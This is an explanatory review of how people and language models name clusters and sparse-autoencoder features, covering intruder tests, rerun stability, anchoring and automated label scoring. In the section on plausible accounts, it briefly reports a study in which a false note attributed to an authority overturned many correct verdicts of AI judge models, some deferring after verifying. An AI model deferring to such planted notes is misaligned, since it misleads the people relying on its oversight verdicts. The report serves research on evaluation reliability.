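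A biology study, *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues, 2024), used a null model without such an obvious common theme. It asked five language models to name the shared function of real and random sets of genes, and let them decline by reporting zero confidence. GPT-4 declined to name 87% of the random sets and reported medium or high confidence for 98% of the real ones, but Gemini Pro and Mixtral Instruct confidently named random sets. These models are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between models given the same instructions. A labeler offered "None" as an answer may not use it, and only a null model can reveal whether it does.

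### Finding the intruder

Researchers can hide an item that does not belong in a group and ask people to find it, instead of asking them whether the group has a theme. People should usually succeed if they recognise what the other items have in common, and otherwise they can only guess. Cohen and colleagues used a version of this test with conversations.

The test also solves the problem with "political". An intruder from another random cluster would be just as political as the rest, so that theme would not help people find it.

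Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues introduced the test for topic models in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009). They fitted three kinds of model to 8,447 New York Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics each. For each topic in the test, they took the five most probable words and added an intruder, a word improbable in that topic but probable in another. Using a word that was probable in another topic kept people from spotting the intruder just because it was rare. Eight online workers looked at each shuffled set of six words and chose the one that did not belong. A topic's score was the share of workers who found the intruder, and guessing would give one in six.

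Most people would pick out "apple" as the intruder among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". But one of the newspaper topics included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers agreed that "taxis" was the intruder, but the model had placed it in the topic, so at most one worker found the real intruder.

A second version of the test checked whether topics suited the documents the model had assigned to them. Workers read a document's title and opening sentences, along with the top words of four topics: the document's three most probable topics and one intruder. Spotting the intruder was easy for the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, but hard for the article on books, which covers history, science and commerce.

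Chang and colleagues then compared the results with the usual statistical measure of a topic model, which is how well it predicts the words of documents it was not fitted to. The correlated topic model, which allows some topics to occur together more than others, generally predicted best, but people found its topics the least coherent. Across all the models, better prediction tended to go with lower scores on the intruder test. The test itself may explain part of this, because an intruder from a closely related topic is harder to find, and the correlated model has more closely related topics. Even so, good statistical fit did not guarantee that people would find the topics meaningful.

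Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to SAE features. They used SAEs trained on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Each trial had five short passages: four that activated the feature and one intruder that did not. They highlighted the tokens on which the feature was active in the four genuine passages, and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. The four genuine passages in each trial had similar levels of activation, which ranged from weak to strong across trials.

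Human accuracy averaged 65% over 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%, which is close to guessing. So most of these features have a pattern that people can recognise, but a substantial minority have little or none. A person or model asked to label those would probably still produce a name.

Two people who tested the same 40 features largely agreed about which were easy, with a correlation of 0.87 between their scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69. On the full set of 56 features, Claude's scores correlated with human scores at 0.84, and those of four other language models at 0.64 to 0.83. People generally scored higher than Claude, which suggests the models were not relying on patterns too obscure for people to see.

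These correlations are encouraging, but the two people saw only three to five trials per feature. Paulo and Belrose did the human testing themselves, so ordinary raters might do worse. The correlations also measure agreement about which features are recognisable, not about what they represent.

An intruder can also be easy to find for the wrong reason. Random highlighting may look odd before anyone has worked out what the feature responds to. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structures, addresses this by copying the pattern of marks from a genuine example onto the intruder. It also reports the opposite problem: in 329 of 5,640 trials (5.8%), the feature was active somewhere inside the intruder, so the intruder partly belonged with the genuine examples. This happened in 22 of 24 trials for one feature,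 enough to make it fail to meet the study's threshold for interpretability.

Miller and Alexander knew of the intruder test but decided against it. A biography can mention both politics and family, so it could reasonably belong to more than one cluster, and they thought people would find it too hard to identify an intruder in such short and ambiguous texts. Overlap between two good clusters would indeed lower the score, so a low score would not prove that a cluster is meaningless. But the test would still have been useful, because people could not have done better than guessing on the random clusters, whatever they thought of the biographies. If people had done clearly better on MiniLM's clusters, that would have been stronger evidence than any rating, and it would not have depended on the sample's political theme.

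### Groups that change when the algorithm runs again

A group can pass the intruder test and still be a product of chance. Most of these algorithms start from random values and improve them step by step, and a different start can lead to a different result. Growing doubts about the stability of topic models led to *TopicCheck* (2015), an interactive tool that checks stability by matching up topics.

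Miller and Alexander repeated each method with 50 random starts and compared the resulting groupings in pairs. Their measure, adjusted mutual information, is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that match no better than chance.

| Method | Reviewers' ratings | Average similarity between reruns |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | best | 0.79 |
| LDA | better than random | 0.25 |
| Doc2vec | worse than random | 0.91 |

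Doc2vec produced the most repeatable groups, although reviewers liked them least. Its repeatability may be overstated, because the reruns seem to have repeated only the final grouping and kept the same vectors. LDA produced groups that people could often name, but a rerun would sort the same biographies quite differently. Each name may have fairly described the cluster that the reviewers saw. But if an analyst used one run to report the share of users in a "left leaning" cluster, another run could give a different share, or no such cluster.

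SAE features have the same problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. They counted a feature as shared if the other SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). The two SAEs shared 42% of their features for the small model Pythia 160M and 30% for the much larger Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs were also larger. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

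Many of the unshared features were easy to label. The description "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" predicted one such feature's activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. That feature's nearest match in the other SAE had nothing to do with court citations. Shared features scored higher on average, but a feature that a second run would not find can still have a convincing label.

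Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They matched features between SAEs from separate runs on Pythia 160M and found an average similarity of about 0.80. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because an average of 0.80 leaves room for many poor matches. They also required similarity in only one of the two sets of weights that Paulo and Belrose compared, and chose training settings to make the features as consistent as possible.

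They also checked whether matched features received similar labels. A language model described each feature, and another rated how similar the two descriptions in each pair were, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.28 for the closest matches, which made up 83% of the pairs, and 1.71 for the most distant. A feature's label therefore tends to stay similar only when the feature itself reappears.

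In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature recurs. With a common type of SAE, 52% of the features were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. An older type of SAE had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the model's activations less accurately. SAEs trained on an untrained network had few stable features, but the labels for their features could still score well.

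The unstable features had less effect on the model's predictions, which changed only slightly even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Their automatically written descriptions also tended to differ. The word "substring" appears in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable features, and GPT-5 could tell the two kinds of feature apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone. Someone with only one SAE can therefore use the labels to get a rough idea of which features to distrust, although rerunning the SAE gives much better evidence.

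Together, however, unstable features cover much the same region of the model's activation space in every run, so they are not simply noise. Each run divides that region along different directions, so a feature from one run may have no counterpart in another. A name for one of these features may be accurate for the run it came from, but it should not count as a discovery about the model unless the feature reappears in other runs. A broader name for the whole region might hold across more runs.

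Rare features need the most caution. In Song and colleagues' main experiment, the least active features had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most active. Anyone who uses an SAE to look for rare misbehaviour is likely to depend on less repeatable features.

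## How do expectations and first impressions shape a name?

People usually have some idea of what a group might mean before they have looked at much of it. They may hope to find a particular behaviour, a colleague may have suggested a name, or the first few examples may all happen to be recipes. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that supports such an idea, give it extra weight, and dismiss evidence against it or not look for any. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If several people start from the same idea, both tendencies can lead them to agree on a wrong name.

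An early idea can distort a name in four ways:

- The labeler sees only the strongest examples.
- The labeler reads a suggested name before looking at the evidence.
- The labeler has a ready vocabulary of concepts that they expect to find.
- The labeler tests the name only on cases where it should hold.

Showing labelers only the strongest examples is a flaw in the evidence rather than in their reasoning, but it often creates the first impression they go on to defend.

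### Seeing only the strongest examples

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied single neurons in BERT. The model's final layer gives 768 numbers for each sentence, and they treated each number as a neuron. To interpret a neuron, they read the ten sentences that gave it the highest values. They did this separately for four collections totaling 624,712 sentences: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels.

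Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each collection. Among the Quora questions, its top sentences asked what a song meant. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described a character taking something out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Someone who saw only one collection could have confidently named the neuron, but the name would have depended on which collection they saw.

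The researchers then annotated sets of ten sentences, with two people annotating each set. They did not know whether a set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in BERT's activation space, or sentences picked at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 82% of the random-direction sets, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. So the patterns among top sentences were mostly real, but they were not evidence that the neuron was special. BERT places similar sentences close together, so a few similar sentences will appear at the far end of almost any direction. Outliers also recur among the top sentences. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all the top-ten places, although the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed them.

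The annotations averaged 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. That average is based on little data, since the published counts include only five neurons for the Quora questions. The annotators also differed a good deal, with one finding 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

This is direct evidence about naming, because the annotators had to find and describe the patterns themselves. It may not fully apply to SAE features, since the sparsity penalty encourages each feature to represent a single concept. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that some ordinary neurons may also avoid the illusion. It studies neurons that make one particular next word more likely, and draws their top examples from at least two kinds of text. But it also looks only at the strongest activity, so it cannot rule out a different pattern at weaker activity.

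### Reading a suggestion first

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to find and name the topics in long interviews about AI policy in India. Two of them first received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4. Working alone, those two listed 14 and 12 topics, then agreed on a joint list of 12. The other two listed 14 and 21, and their joint list had 27. The experts who had seen GPT-4's list mostly merged or deleted its topics and added few of their own. All four later agreed on a final list of 20, which included five topics that GPT-4 had missed, among them policing and surveillance.

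This study also concerns naming itself, but with only two people on each side, the difference may reflect the people more than the suggestions. A second stage controlled for this better by having each expert assign topics from the final list to one new interview with GPT-4's suggestions and to another without them. The experts' average kappa with GPT-4 was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. It rose for every expert, from 0.60 to 0.62 for one and from 0.29 to 0.84 for another.

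Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found a similar effect among 410 online workers. The workers chose labels from a fixed list, so the experiment tested how people apply names, not how they invent them. In the main part, five people read each of 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccination. A majority of each quote's readers chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed when they could not see its suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they could, even if the interface disclosed that the suggestions came from an AI. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted the suggested labels in advance.

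The workers failed simple comprehension questions about as often with suggestions as without, so they had not simply stopped reading. They also felt more confident with the suggestions. But the results changed, and the number of quotes about "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19.

Neither study had an answer key, so neither can show that the suggestions made the labels worse. GPT-4's suggestions may have reminded people of topics they would have accepted anyway. But agreement is much weaker evidence when people have all seen the same suggestion, because a high kappa may then mostly measure how persuasive the suggestion was.

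### Three experts and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues observed anchoring on SAE features in their study of DECODE, an interface for checking explanations written by language models. Three models each explained features from an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, the user can see activating examples from four levels of strength, the three explanations, and the phrases the explanations agree on.

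The user decides whether the explanations fit and, if not, what went wrong. There are five categories: the feature is well explained, the explanations missed a pattern in the wording, they missed a pattern in the context, the examples have no common pattern, or two features divide one concept arbitrarily. No one could inspect all 16,384 features, so a classifier learns from the user's decisions and categorizes the rest.

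Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours categorising features by hand, and assigned final categories to 88, 85 and 106 features. Agreement between pairs of researchers ranged from a kappa of 0.48 to 0.66. Each pair had only 16 to 25 hand-categorised features in common, so each kappa is a rough estimate. The researchers disagreed mainly about how clear a pattern had to be for a feature to count as well explained rather than as noise.

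Kim and colleagues then compared the results with a reference set of the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand. They used macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the five categories. A category's F1 score is high only if most of the features put there belong there and few that belong are missing. A perfect score is 1.

| Who or what chose the categories | Macro-F1 |
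|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert plus the classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts plus their classifiers | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| All three experts | 0.62 |
| One expert, hand-made decisions only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert's classifier only | 0.23 to 0.29 |

The last two rows suggest that most of the improvement came from leaving fewer features to the classifier, rather than from experts correcting each other's mistakes. Pooling the experts' decisions replaced many of the classifier's guesses with decisions made by hand, for a net gain of 158 correct categories. Majority voting on the features that several experts had examined gained only 9. On the features they examined, individual experts did about as well as the group.

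One expert, P2, tended to read the phrases that the explanations shared before reading the examples. For feature 10361, the shared phrase was "missing". P2 searched the examples for that idea, found few matches, and decided that the explanations needed revision. At a later stage, P2 looked more closely and saw that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict to "well explained". P2 reversed two more decisions in the same way. The other two experts formed their own idea from the examples first, and Kim and colleagues did not see this problem in their sessions.

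P2 rejected a good explanation and seems to have done so after taking one word too literally and looking for the wrong thing. People usually worry more that a machine's suggestion will lead someone to accept a bad explanation. That mistake would have been harder to notice in this session, because features whose explanations needed revision were inspected again, but those that P2 called well explained were not.

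A suggestion can also help. Another expert, P1, found no common concept in the examples for feature 582. P1 then considered the shared phrase "careful examination of records", went back to the examples, found several mismatches and rejected the phrase.

These episodes are suggestive, but they involve three people who chose their own reading order. P2 might have made the same mistakes in any order. Testing the effect of order would require assigning it at random and including many more people. The experts also judged finished explanations rather than writing names, so this is only indirect evidence about naming.

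The reference set may be affected by the same kind of anchoring. One of the paper's authors and Claude Opus 4.8 first categorised the features independently, but the author then consulted the model's reasons before settling on the final answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the set reflects one author's reading of the categories and is not an independent truth.

### Accepting a plausible account

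People may accept an account simply because it comes with an explanation. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with image classifiers. Online workers saw a photograph of a bird, a classifier's prediction, and a visual explanation, such as a heat map of the regions that mattered most. The researchers hid the species names so that workers couldn't rely on their knowledge of birds. They tested four kinds of explanation, with 50 workers for each.

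Workers believed wrong predictions in 53.6% to 67.2% of cases, depending on the kind of explanation. They believed correct predictions somewhat more often, in 66.0% to 75.6% of cases. For one popular kind of heat map, the difference was only about five percentage points.

In another task, workers saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. When the classifier had been right, they succeeded 34% to 71% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it had been wrong, they succeeded 26% of the time with one of the two kinds of explanation tested and 32% with the other.

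Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute the workers' trust to confirmation bias. But no group judged the predictions without explanations, so workers may instead have assumed that a computer is usually right, or may just prefer to answer "yes". The task also differs from naming, because a prediction about a photograph has a correct answer. Still, someone who checks a label by reading it beside a few examples makes a similar judgment, and the bird results give little reason to trust such checks.

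Language models can have the same weakness. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that judge an agent's work and can use tools to verify it. A single false note attributed to an authority overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. Some judges verified the result, reached the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note. The study tested verdicts on tasks rather than names for clusters, but a researcher who mentions a favourite hypothesis in the instructions to a labeling model may create a similar situation.

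### Expecting certain concepts

An expectation can also come from the labeler's field. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who uses an AI model to diagnose metabolic disorders from medical images. The model's explanations highlight fat in the liver. The doctor knows fatty liver as a medical condition and assumes the model has learned to recognise it. But the highlighting only shows which pixels influenced the diagnosis, and the model could be responding to their brightness or texture.

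A safety researcher looking for deception might give the name "deception" to a feature that is active on any story in which characters keep secrets. Clio makes such an expectation explicit with its instruction to prefer harmful names when a cluster clearly describes harmful behaviour.

The evidence here is thinner than for suggested names, because the doctor is hypothetical and none of these studies gave people different vocabularies and compared the names they chose. People also need some vocabulary to name a group at all. A doctor who had never heard of fatty liver would be less likely to make this mistake, but also less likely to notice when the model really had learned the concept.

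### Testing only where the name should hold

Once people have a name in mind, they often test it on cases where they expect it to fit. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), which is about how people read rules found by machine learning, calls this the *positive test strategy*. It differs slightly from confirmation bias because people can use it on an idea they have just thought of and do not yet believe.

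Suppose a feature's strongest examples are "Preheat the oven", "Whisk the eggs" and "Drain the pasta". The labeler names the feature "cooking instructions" and tries some new sentences.

| New sentence | Prediction from the name | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Simmer the sauce for ten minutes. | active | active |
| Chop two onions. | active | active |
| Fold the flour into the eggs. | active | active |
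| Unplug the router and wait a minute. | inactive | active |

The name "cooking instructions" passes three tests and fails the fourth, because the feature is active on instructions of any kind. The text the feature came from happened to contain many recipes. More sentences about cooking would not have revealed the error, because "cooking instructions" and "instructions" make the same prediction for all of them.

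Positive tests can show that a name is too broad, as "Chop two onions" would have done if the feature were active only on oven temperatures. But they cannot show that a name is too narrow, which is an easy mistake for a labeler who starts from a few similar examples.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how often people's descriptions of machine-found groups hold up in new cases. They used two algorithms designed to group images that share a theme and on which an object detector makes many mistakes. Fifteen computer science students looked at 20 images from each group and described the kind of image on which they thought the detector did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". They also marked which of the 20 fitted their description. As a control, some groups consisted of randomly chosen errors.

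The researchers then looked for new images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. They found enough images to test 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 70 of those (51%) were correct. The rate was 73% for one algorithm, 49% for the other and 35% for the random errors. Only the 73% rate differed significantly from the rate for random errors.

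A description that fitted more of the 20 images was no more likely to be correct. The correlation was 0.06, and even among descriptions that fitted at least 15 images, only 60% were correct, about the same as for the two algorithms overall. This is probably because of how the algorithms select images. Suppose a detector misses 5% of airplanes, both at dusk and at other times. An algorithm searching for errors can still fill a group with airplanes the detector missed at dusk. "Airplanes at dusk" would fit every image in the group, but it would be incorrect because the detector does no worse at dusk.

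Three students described each group. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the algorithm-found groups and all different for 30%. This is some of the most direct evidence on naming, because people described machine-found groups in their own words and the researchers checked the descriptions on new data. The 51% is not a general error rate for names, because each description was also a claim that the detector did worse on such images. An ordinary label for a cluster of conversations includes no such claim.

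Several students wanted to see more than the 20 images, and one wanted to retrieve others to check how good the description was. Johnson and colleagues note that most tools for checking such descriptions retrieve the images most similar to those that suggested the description. They propose retrieving counter-evidence instead. Explicitly asking people to look for evidence on both sides may also help. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* reports an experiment in which this instruction reduced a closely related bias from 50% to 27.5%.

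### Treating the name as a hypothesis

People can still interpret groups after an algorithm has found them. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that explanations made after the fact can contribute to scientific knowledge even if they are only approximate, provided that researchers state their limits and test the ideas they suggest. Human experts also suffer from confirmation bias, and scientists have ways to manage it without giving up expert judgment.

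Oh's main example is a study of pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Researchers expected the insulin-producing beta cells to be most informative, but a model predicted the disease better from other cell types and nerve tissue. Its explanations also suggested that clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. The researchers measured that distance and found a significant association after accounting for age, sex and body mass index. So an explanation can lead people away from their expectations, as long as someone tests it.

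Oh's argument is a good defence of names that people test, but it gives little support to names reported without testing. Oh relies on one case, doesn't say how much testing is enough, and deliberately excludes unsupervised learning, which produces clusters and SAE features. Johnson and colleagues' results fit the argument reasonably well, because a description with a 51% chance of being correct is a poor finding but can be a useful hypothesis if checking it takes only a few dozen images.

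Cinà and colleagues propose a more formal procedure, which they call *semantic match*. Researchers first write down what they expect in the form "if A, then B". A says which cases the expectation covers, and B says what the model's explanation should look like in those cases. The simplest measure is how often the expectation holds:

```
validity = P(B holds | A holds)
```

Validity depends on a sharp cutoff, so two other measures supplement it. Both use the distance between the explanation for a reference case, which meets the expectation, and the explanations for other cases. The first is the median distance, and a small value means the explanations are generally similar to the reference. The second, AUC, is the probability that a case that meets the expectation is closer to the reference than one that does not. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

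In one experiment, a model looked at pictures of coloured shapes and judged whether the red one was big or small compared with the others. It was right 91.5% of the time. Cinà and colleagues measured how much of each decision came from the red shape and found that the share was limited. Even when they included the largest and smallest shapes, the total was usually under half, although these shapes and the red one are all anyone needs to answer correctly. They concluded that the model relied partly on irrelevant patterns. Without a stated expectation, people could easily have taken the high accuracy as evidence that the model worked as intended.

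The two added measures are easy to misread. In the same experiment, "at least 10% of the decision comes from the red shape" and "less than 5% comes from the red shape" both scored well, although they cannot both be true of the same picture. AUC measures how easy the two kinds of case are to tell apart, not which kind is more common. In another experiment, the median distance fell from 0.20 to 0.09 after the researchers stopped counting a variable irrelevant to their hypothesis. The change was sensible, but adjusting a measure after seeing a disappointing result is also a common way for researchers' expectations to influence the findings.

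Semantic match tests which parts of an input influence a decision, so it would need to be adapted for names. Before opening the activating examples for an SAE feature, a researcher could write down the meaning they expect, which texts should and should not activate the feature, and what result would count as failure. This would not help when nobody has any expectation about the feature, but the labeler can at least look at the examples before reading anyone else's name for them.

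## How are labels written and scored automatically, and do people agree with them?

A sparse autoencoder has far too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers automate the work with a procedure called *autointerpretability*. A language model, the *explainer*, reads each feature's activating examples and writes a label. A second model, the *scorer*, uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in other passages. The score measures how well these predictions match the feature's real activity.

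### From activating examples to a score

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, developed a new way of training SAEs and used autointerpretability to check that the features were still easy to interpret. They print their instructions for one feature of Gemma-2-2B in full, which makes each step easy to follow:

1. They ran about two million tokens of text through the model and recorded where the feature was active.
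2. They gave the explainer 15 of these passages, strongest first, with the active words marked. The marked words included "round", "circular" and "cylindrical".
3. The explainer summed up the pattern in one sentence of at most 30 words. It wrote that the feature is active on words for round or circular shapes.
4. They gave the scorer only this sentence and 15 new passages, and asked which of them should activate the feature.
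5. They compared the answers with the feature's real activity. The score is the share of correct answers.

Five of the 15 new passages mention something round, such as a watch bezel or a crater. A sixth mentions the eleventh round of a sports series. The other nine have nothing to do with shapes, so the scorer can get most answers right if it can distinguish passages about round things from passages about Facebook or bank transactions.

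This kind of score is called detection, and it is one of four in common use.

| Score | What the scorer does with the label | What a good label achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predicts how active the feature is on every token | predicted and actual activity rise and fall together (a correlation near 1) |
| Detection | picks out the passages that activate the feature | most of the answers are correct |
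| Fuzzing | looks at passages with some words marked, and decides whether the marks are on the words that activate the feature | the scorer accepts the correct marks and rejects the wrong ones |
| Purity | judges whether passages that strongly activate the feature fit the label | most of the passages fit |

In cluster analysis, purity usually means the share of a cluster's members that belong to its most common known category. Features have no known categories, so here purity is measured against the label instead.

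### How a label that is too broad can score well

In a 2024 post about automatic labelling, EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, describes a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Suppose a detection test uses ten passages that activate this feature and ten that do not. The result depends on how the researchers choose the inactive passages. If they pick them at random, probably none will contain "stop", but they could instead look for other uses of the word, such as "bus stop".

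| Label | Active passages found | Accuracy with random passages | Accuracy with other uses of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |
| the word "stop" | 10 of 10 | 100% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 6 of 10 | 80% | 80% |

With random inactive passages, the label "the word 'stop'" gets a perfect score, the same as the correct label. It fails only when the inactive passages also contain "stop", because the scorer then marks all ten of them as active. The label that is too narrow scores 80% in both cases.

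Researchers often report two numbers that separate these errors. *Recall* is the share of the active passages that the scorer finds, and *precision* is the share of its "active" answers that are correct. A broad label has high recall and, if the test is hard enough, low precision. A narrow label has the opposite problem. The F1 score combines the two:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
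```

The other scores might not reveal that the label is too broad. Its purity is 100%, since every passage that activates the feature contains "stop". Fuzzing would usually miss the error too, because a wrong mark on a random word is easy to reject. EleutherAI points out that simulation also favours broad labels, because a scorer that predicted activity on every "stop" could still reach a high correlation.

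### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this way of writing and scoring labels in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They applied it to neurons because SAEs for language models were not yet in wide use. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, wrote and scored the labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model.

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes, describes how a team used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 XL and score the labels. The team ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL, and GPT-4 labeled each neuron based on the 20 passages that activated it most. GPT-4 then used the label to simulate the neuron's activity, and the label's score was the correlation between the simulated and real activity. The team also tried a more direct test, replacing the neuron's activity with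 the simulated values and measuring how much GPT-2 XL's output changed. That test was too expensive to use widely, so they relied mostly on the correlation.

GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons, but the vast majority of its labels scored poorly. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, just over 1,000 labels, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. In one layer that Atkinson and Feucht describe, the average score was 0.147. OpenAI's researchers then searched that layer for directions easier to explain than single neurons, and raised the average to 0.718. Some of the neurons may have had no simple description, however good the explainer.

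Contractors also wrote labels for the study. OpenAI reports that even GPT-4's labels were worse than the human ones, but its summary doesn't give the size of the gap. The human labels were better for predicting a neuron's activity. This doesn't show that the contractors agreed with each other, because two of them could have scored well with different labels. The team did check that people preferred labels with higher scores, so high scores did not come from a hidden code that only GPT-4 could read.

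One member of the team found a neuron for "don't stop" and was the first to notice that GPT-4's labels tended to be too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the labels more strictly, treating each one as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts about a certain concept and on no others. Even GPT-4's highest-confidence labels had high error rates, and changing the neurons' activity had little or none of the effect on GPT-2 XL that the labels implied.

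These results concern models that are now several generations old. GPT-4's performance doesn't indicate what current explainers can do, though the procedure has changed less than the models have.

### Cheaper scores and closer counterexamples

Simulation is slow because the scorer must make a prediction for every token. EleutherAI's 2024 post introduced an open-source pipeline for SAE features that uses detection and fuzzing instead. The detection test used five passages from each tenth of the feature's range of activity and 20 random passages on which the feature was inactive. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score, so the methods broadly agree on which labels are good but would often rank two similar labels differently. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) then applied the approach to many kinds of SAE in *Automatically Interpreting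 Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. The approach is now a standard tool, and Jin and colleagues based their evaluation on it.

One member of the EleutherAI team also labeled 35 features by hand. The team notes that people do not always write labels with these scores in mind, and that labels people consider good might need a different kind of score. This complicates comparisons between human and automatic labels. The label "apologies" may be all a reader needs, even though a longer label listing ten apologetic phrases would give the scorer more information.

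The same team made the test harder by choosing comparison passages from similar features. For each feature, they found the ten features with the most similar directions and used those features' strongest examples as the inactive passages. Detection accuracy fell from above 80% to about chance. The labels were usually good enough to distinguish a feature from random text, but not from the features most similar to it. Some of the fall came from a flaw in the test, because similar features are often active on the same passages and the team had not removed passages where both were active.

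Researchers can also use difficult cases to improve a label. OpenAI had already raised its scores by asking GPT-4 to propose counterexamples, then revising each label based on how the neuron responded to them. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) develops both ideas, using closer counterexamples to expose labels that are too broad. For the "stop" feature, "bus stop" would be a close counterexample.

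*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives the explainer close counterexamples before it writes a label. The paper labels *experts*, parts of a language model that each process only some of the tokens. A component called the router chooses a few experts for each token, and the label should describe when it chooses a particular one. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues found the 45 SAE features that did most to make the router choose it. For each feature, they showed the explainer passages where the feature was active and the router chose the expert, and passages where the feature was active but the router did not choose it, so the explainer had to find what distinguished the two sets. The instructions also told the explainer to say when the examples shared no specific pattern, which is sensible, though some models seldom do so.

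On GPT-OSS-20B, these labels had an average F1 of 0.49. The average was 0.42 when the explainer saw passages that the router had sent to the expert, not grouped by feature. It was also 0.42 when the explainer saw only the most common words and word pairs for that expert. The F1 scores don't show how these two simpler methods differed. Labels from whole passages were too broad, with a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.30. Labels from word pairs were narrower, with a recall of 0.59 and a precision of 0.39.

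F1 scores also depend on the mix of passages in the test. In Lasy and colleagues' test, the router had chosen the expert in 15 of every 100 passages, about as often as it does in practice. A scorer that always answered "yes" would get an F1 of 0.26 on that mix, but 0.67 if the test had equal numbers of both kinds of passage. Herbst and colleagues (2026) had reported F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts, using a balanced test, the strongest examples and a more lenient scorer. When Lasy and colleagues ran that method on their own test, it averaged 0.38. The labels differed, so the comparison is not exact, but it is a good reason to check how each paper chose its passages before comparing their F1 scores.

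### Do people make the same predictions as the scorer?

Researchers use scorers in place of human judges, so it matters whether people would give the same answers. Lasy and colleagues checked this with 150 passages, six for each of 25 experts. Two people and the scorer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, independently judged whether each passage matched the expert's label.

| | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
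| Between the two people | 80.7% | 0.49 |
| Between people and the scorer | 85.7% | 0.60 |

The difference between the rows is not statistically significant, and part of it comes from how each row counts agreement. The two people disagreed on about 29 passages. With only two possible answers, the scorer always matched one of them, so those passages count as disagreements in the first row but as half agreements in the second. The other 121 passages, where the two people gave the same answer, provide a more useful comparison. If the second row pools both people's answers, the scorer differed from them on only about seven of these passages, which is good evidence that it can replace a human rater in this task.

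The disagreement between the two people is more surprising, because both saw the same label. The labels may explain it, since experts often respond to several unrelated things. One label covers words for bruises and other injuries, technical writing, the ends of brand names, and electronic components. Most people would recognise a bruise or a diode, but they could easily disagree about what counts as technical writing. Lasy and colleagues suggest that the two raters also used different thresholds for borderline cases.

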